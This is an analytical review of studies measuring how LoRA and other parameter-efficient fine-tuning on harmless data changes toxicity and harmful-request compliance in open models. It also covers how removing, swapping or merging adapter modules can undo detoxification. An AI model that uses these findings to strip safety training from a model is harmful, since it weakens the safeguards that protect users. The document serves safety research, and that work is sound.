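A developer who releases a detoxified model's weights can't control how other people fine-tune it. Most people who fine-tune with the original weights frozen use LoRA. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the settings of 49,982 parameter-efficient modules from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 48,007 were LoRA modules.

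Two studies tested whether later training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes a model less safe, even when the training data are harmless. The earlier one found that LoRA brought toxicity back in five of six models. The later one, by Taraghi and colleagues, found that LoRA mostly preserved or improved safety.

### LoRA training on ordinary instructions

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They first measured how much the developers had reduced toxicity through instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant. They then trained each assistant with LoRA for one pass through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content.

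The test had 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 extremely toxic prompts from the same collection, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa scored the continuations, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After LoRA on Dolly | Random prompts only, before and after LoRA |
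|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 2.8%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 1.0%, 2.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 0.5%, 3.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.2%, 1.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% | 0.8%, 1.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

These rates are much lower than the toxicity probabilities in earlier cases, which depend on the worst of 25 continuations. The classifier also detects abuse aimed at groups of people, so it may miss other insults and swearing.

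Instruction tuning had lowered toxicity by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points. Later LoRA training undid 86% of that reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and 90% in Gemma-2-2B. It left Gemma-2B more toxic than its base model. On the extremely toxic prompts, Gemma-2B's toxicity rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6%.

Llama-2-7B was the exception. Its rate fell by 0.5 points, about 12 continuations in 2,400, which is too little to distinguish from no change. (The paper's text gives the drop as 0.1 points, but its table shows 0.5.) The changes on random prompts were also small for some models. Phi-3.5-mini's rate on them rose from 1.2% to 1.4%, or two more toxic continuations in 1,000, so nearly all of its overall increase came from the other prompts.

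Hawkins and colleagues used a Bayesian model to compare the classifier's scores before and after training, and found a credible increase for every model except Llama-2-7B. Their model assumes that scores follow a t-distribution, which gives little weight to extreme values. Since most continuations are harmless and only a few score near 1, the estimate may mainly reflect small shifts among harmless texts. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. For two toxicity rates p₁ and p₂, each from n prompts, the standard error of the difference is about

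√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

For Phi-3.5-mini, which had the smallest increase (2.5 points), this gives 0.6 points. However, the calculation covers only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs.

### Forgetting or learning a new habit

Hawkins and colleagues propose two explanations. The models may forget their instruction tuning, in which case each should drift back toward the toxicity of its base model. Or they may learn a way of responding from the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should end up about equally toxic.

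The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Before LoRA training, the six rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%. Afterward, five were between 5.8% and 7.3%. The second explanation would also explain why Llama-2-7B hardly changed, since it started at 6.3%. Forgetting fits Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which ended close to their base models, but not Gemma-2B, which ended almost four percentage points above its base model. Training the same assistants on a second harmless dataset would be a better test, because if forgetting is the cause, each model should end at the same rate with either dataset.

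Training on a dataset without abusive text could still make a model produce more of it. An assistant may respond to a hateful fragment by objecting or changing the subject. Training on Dolly encourages direct answers, which could weaken that habit.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested versions of the assistants that other people had trained and shared. A version of Llama-3.1-8B for Chinese produced toxic text on 10.2% of the extremely toxic prompts, compared with 7.2% for the original assistant, while a version for German did so on 5.7%. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support had an overall toxicity rate of 2.4%, up from 1.1%. The training methods and data were not fully known, so these differences can't be attributed to LoRA. None of the shared models came with safety results, so a user could not have known whether toxicity had risen or fallen.

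### Four parameter-efficient methods compared

Taraghi and colleagues trained chat versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-Tuning, a form of prompt tuning that generates its input vectors with a small network. They used about 20,800 examples from either UltraChat or UltraFeedback, two collections of chatbot conversations. They varied the learning rate, number of epochs and objective (ordinary supervised training or DPO), and ran each combination three times. After they excluded 29 models that failed or could no longer hold a conversation, 235 remained.

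The safety test had 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. For six of the categories, the table shows the percentage of safe answers before training. The last column gives the average change in percentage points across all the trained models.

| Category | LLaMA | Gemma | Qwen | Mistral | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | −4.91 |
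| Adult content | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76.7 | −6.15 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | −2.07 |
| Fraud and deception | 86.7 | 90 | 70 | 26.7 | −7.37 |
| Malware | 96.7 | 90 | 70 | 13.3 | +1.93 |
| Tailored financial advice | 66.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | −1.47 |
| All 11 categories | 93.9 | 92.1 | 83.9 | 55.2 | −2.58 |

The overall drop in safety of 2.58 points was not statistically significant, but it combines methods with opposite effects. Safety rose with IA3 and fell with prompt tuning and P-Tuning. It also rose with LoRA, but the p-value was 0.059, just above the study's threshold of 0.05. But answers about child abuse became less safe with all four methods. In the hate category, which is the closest to toxicity, IA3 improved safety, prompt tuning and P-Tuning reduced it, and LoRA made no significant difference.

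The base model mattered as much as the method. Gemma lost the most safety overall, mainly with the prompt methods, and was fairly stable with LoRA and IA3. Qwen had the best average change in safety. Mistral's safety improved considerably with LoRA and IA3 but fell by up to 20 points with P-Tuning. LLaMA appeared stable with every method, but its prompt-tuning result is based on at most three models, because the researchers excluded at least 15 of the 18 prompt-tuned versions that failed or wrote very poor answers.

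### How far the ranking of methods holds

In a follow-up, Taraghi and colleagues varied each method's settings, using supervised training on UltraFeedback. The changes in safety are averages over the four models.

| Method | Setting | Change in safety, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 |
| IA3 | Two choices of activations to scale | +1.0, +0.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 20, 50, 100 vectors | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 |
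| P-Tuning | 20, 50, 100 vectors | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 |

LoRA improved safety at every rank. P-Tuning was harmful only with 20 vectors, the number used in the main experiment, so its poor result there may not apply to longer prompts. With only four models to compare, none of the differences between settings was statistically significant.

IA3 may have a good record partly because it learns very little. With the main choice of activations, all four measures of social bias and fairness stayed the same to three decimal places, on average, and safety changed by about three answers in 330. This explanation is uncertain, because the other choice shifted one fairness measure noticeably. The LoRA and IA3 models that became safer also tended to become less useful in conversation, so some of the safety gain may come from refusing more often.

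The researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 of the answers. It ranked the methods in the same order as Llama Guard 2, with LoRA safest at 15.8% unsafe answers and P-Tuning worst at 32.5%. This supports the ranking, but the check did not include the models before training, so it can't confirm that LoRA or IA3 made them safer.

### Why the findings on LoRA differ

The two studies share no models, and much of LoRA's apparent benefit probably comes from Mistral. Mistral's developers say it has no moderation mechanism, and it gave safe answers to only 55% of the requests before training, so almost any polite chat data could improve on that. A gain of about 20 points in Mistral alone would produce the average gain of 4.9 points over four models, and Taraghi and colleagues describe the other three as fairly stable with LoRA. The models that Hawkins and colleagues tested had much less room to improve.

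Mistral explains the improvement but not why LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma kept their safety.

Chatbots wrote the answers in UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The answers in both datasets probably resemble what a chat model would write anyway. Dolly's answers, which people wrote, are less like a chat model's output.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unfamiliar answers. They used LoRA to train a 1-billion-weight Llama and a 7-billion-weight Mistral on Dolly and on Alpaca, another instruction dataset. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training on either dataset. The researchers then had Llama answer the same questions itself and trained it on those answers. Compliance rose far less, and after one pass through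 the Dolly questions it fell slightly. LoRA was the same in both experiments, so the content of the answers must have caused most of the harm.

This evidence is weaker because the paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, the models were learning to comply with requests rather than losing earlier safety training.

*HyperSafe* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on ordinary data raised average rates of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The increases were largest after training on instruction-following and common-sense data.

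Hawkins and colleagues counted hateful continuations, while Taraghi and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests. The two can change separately, because a model can agree to write an insult and then produce something mild. When Fraser and colleagues asked for hate speech, LoRA training on Dolly made Llama comply more often but hardly changed the Perspective API toxicity of its answers, while Mistral's answers became clearly more toxic.

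Automated judges can also label a model's answers harmful when training has only made them meaningless. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on ordinary tasks. Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on yes-or-no questions and rose to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. But the model trained on science questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these answers unsafe.

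The choice of test can reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first two epochs of training and then recovered. Hawkins and colleagues stopped after one epoch, so they may have tested their models near the worst point. But Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery in five epochs, and Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference between one epoch and five.

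The difference in training data is the best-supported explanation for why LoRA did harm in one study and little in the other, because Fraser and colleagues changed only the answers. A direct test would be to train the same assistants on both Dolly and UltraFeedback, then measure toxic continuations and harmful compliance in each. It would need several runs, because compliance in one of Fraser and colleagues' Llama models ranged from 73% to 82% when only the random seed changed.

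It is also unclear whether LoRA brings back less toxicity than full fine-tuning would, since neither study tested full fine-tuning. Both studies started from models that had not been detoxified with LoRA or an adapter, so they do not show whether that kind of detoxification lasts longer than the developers' own instruction tuning.

### What happens when someone removes the module

Toxicity can also return without further training if the LoRA module that was trained to reduce it is removed. The module only counteracts the toxic behavior, which remains in the frozen original weights, so removing it leaves the model exactly as toxic as it was before detoxification. The same is true of adapters, prefixes and trained prompts.

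Toxicity can return in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues present quick task switching as an advantage of LoRA, because a server can replace one product BA with another, B′A′. If the first module was for detoxification and the second is for customer support, the switch removes the detoxification. If the developer trained the customer-support module with the detoxification module active, running it alone also gives a combination that nobody has tested.

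Removing a module can also reverse an increase in toxicity. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, the Dolly module caused the increase, so removing it would restore the less toxic assistant.

### What merging changes

Merging a LoRA module adds it to the original matrix W₀ and stores only the result, W₀ + (α/r)BA, so nobody can leave out the detoxification by accident. IA3 can also be merged, because its scaling factors can be multiplied into neighboring matrices. An adapter can't be merged because it contains a nonlinear function, nor can a trained prompt, because it adds positions to the input.

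Merging the module into W₀ leaves the model as toxic as before, because the merged matrix gives the same outputs as W₀ and the separate module did, apart from rounding. Anyone who still has the module can subtract it to recover the original weights, and in most cases the original model is still available to download.

Above all, merging does not protect against later training. If a new task adds an update Δ, the weights become

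W₀ + (α/r)BA + Δ,

whether or not the developer merged the first module. Δ can cancel part of the detoxification in either case. The assistants that Hawkins and colleagues tested already had their instruction tuning in the released weights, and one pass of LoRA training was still enough to reverse most or all of its effect on toxicity in three of the four models with a public base version.

Combining a detoxification module with one that someone trained separately carries a further risk. Adding the two products gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, as intended. Adding the thin matrices first gives

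(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁,

and neither training run produced the last two terms. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against this for that kind of mismatch. It also notes that even the correct sum often performs much worse than the separate models.

A developer can also correct a new module before merging it. SafeLoRA uses the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights to estimate which directions matter for safety. If a new LoRA update departs too far from those directions, it projects the update onto them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate versions with and without this step. For the 8-billion-weight Llama trained on school mathematics, SafeLoRA lowered harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 67.8%. But when the same model was trained on science questions, harmful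 answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7% with SafeLoRA, and accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.9%.
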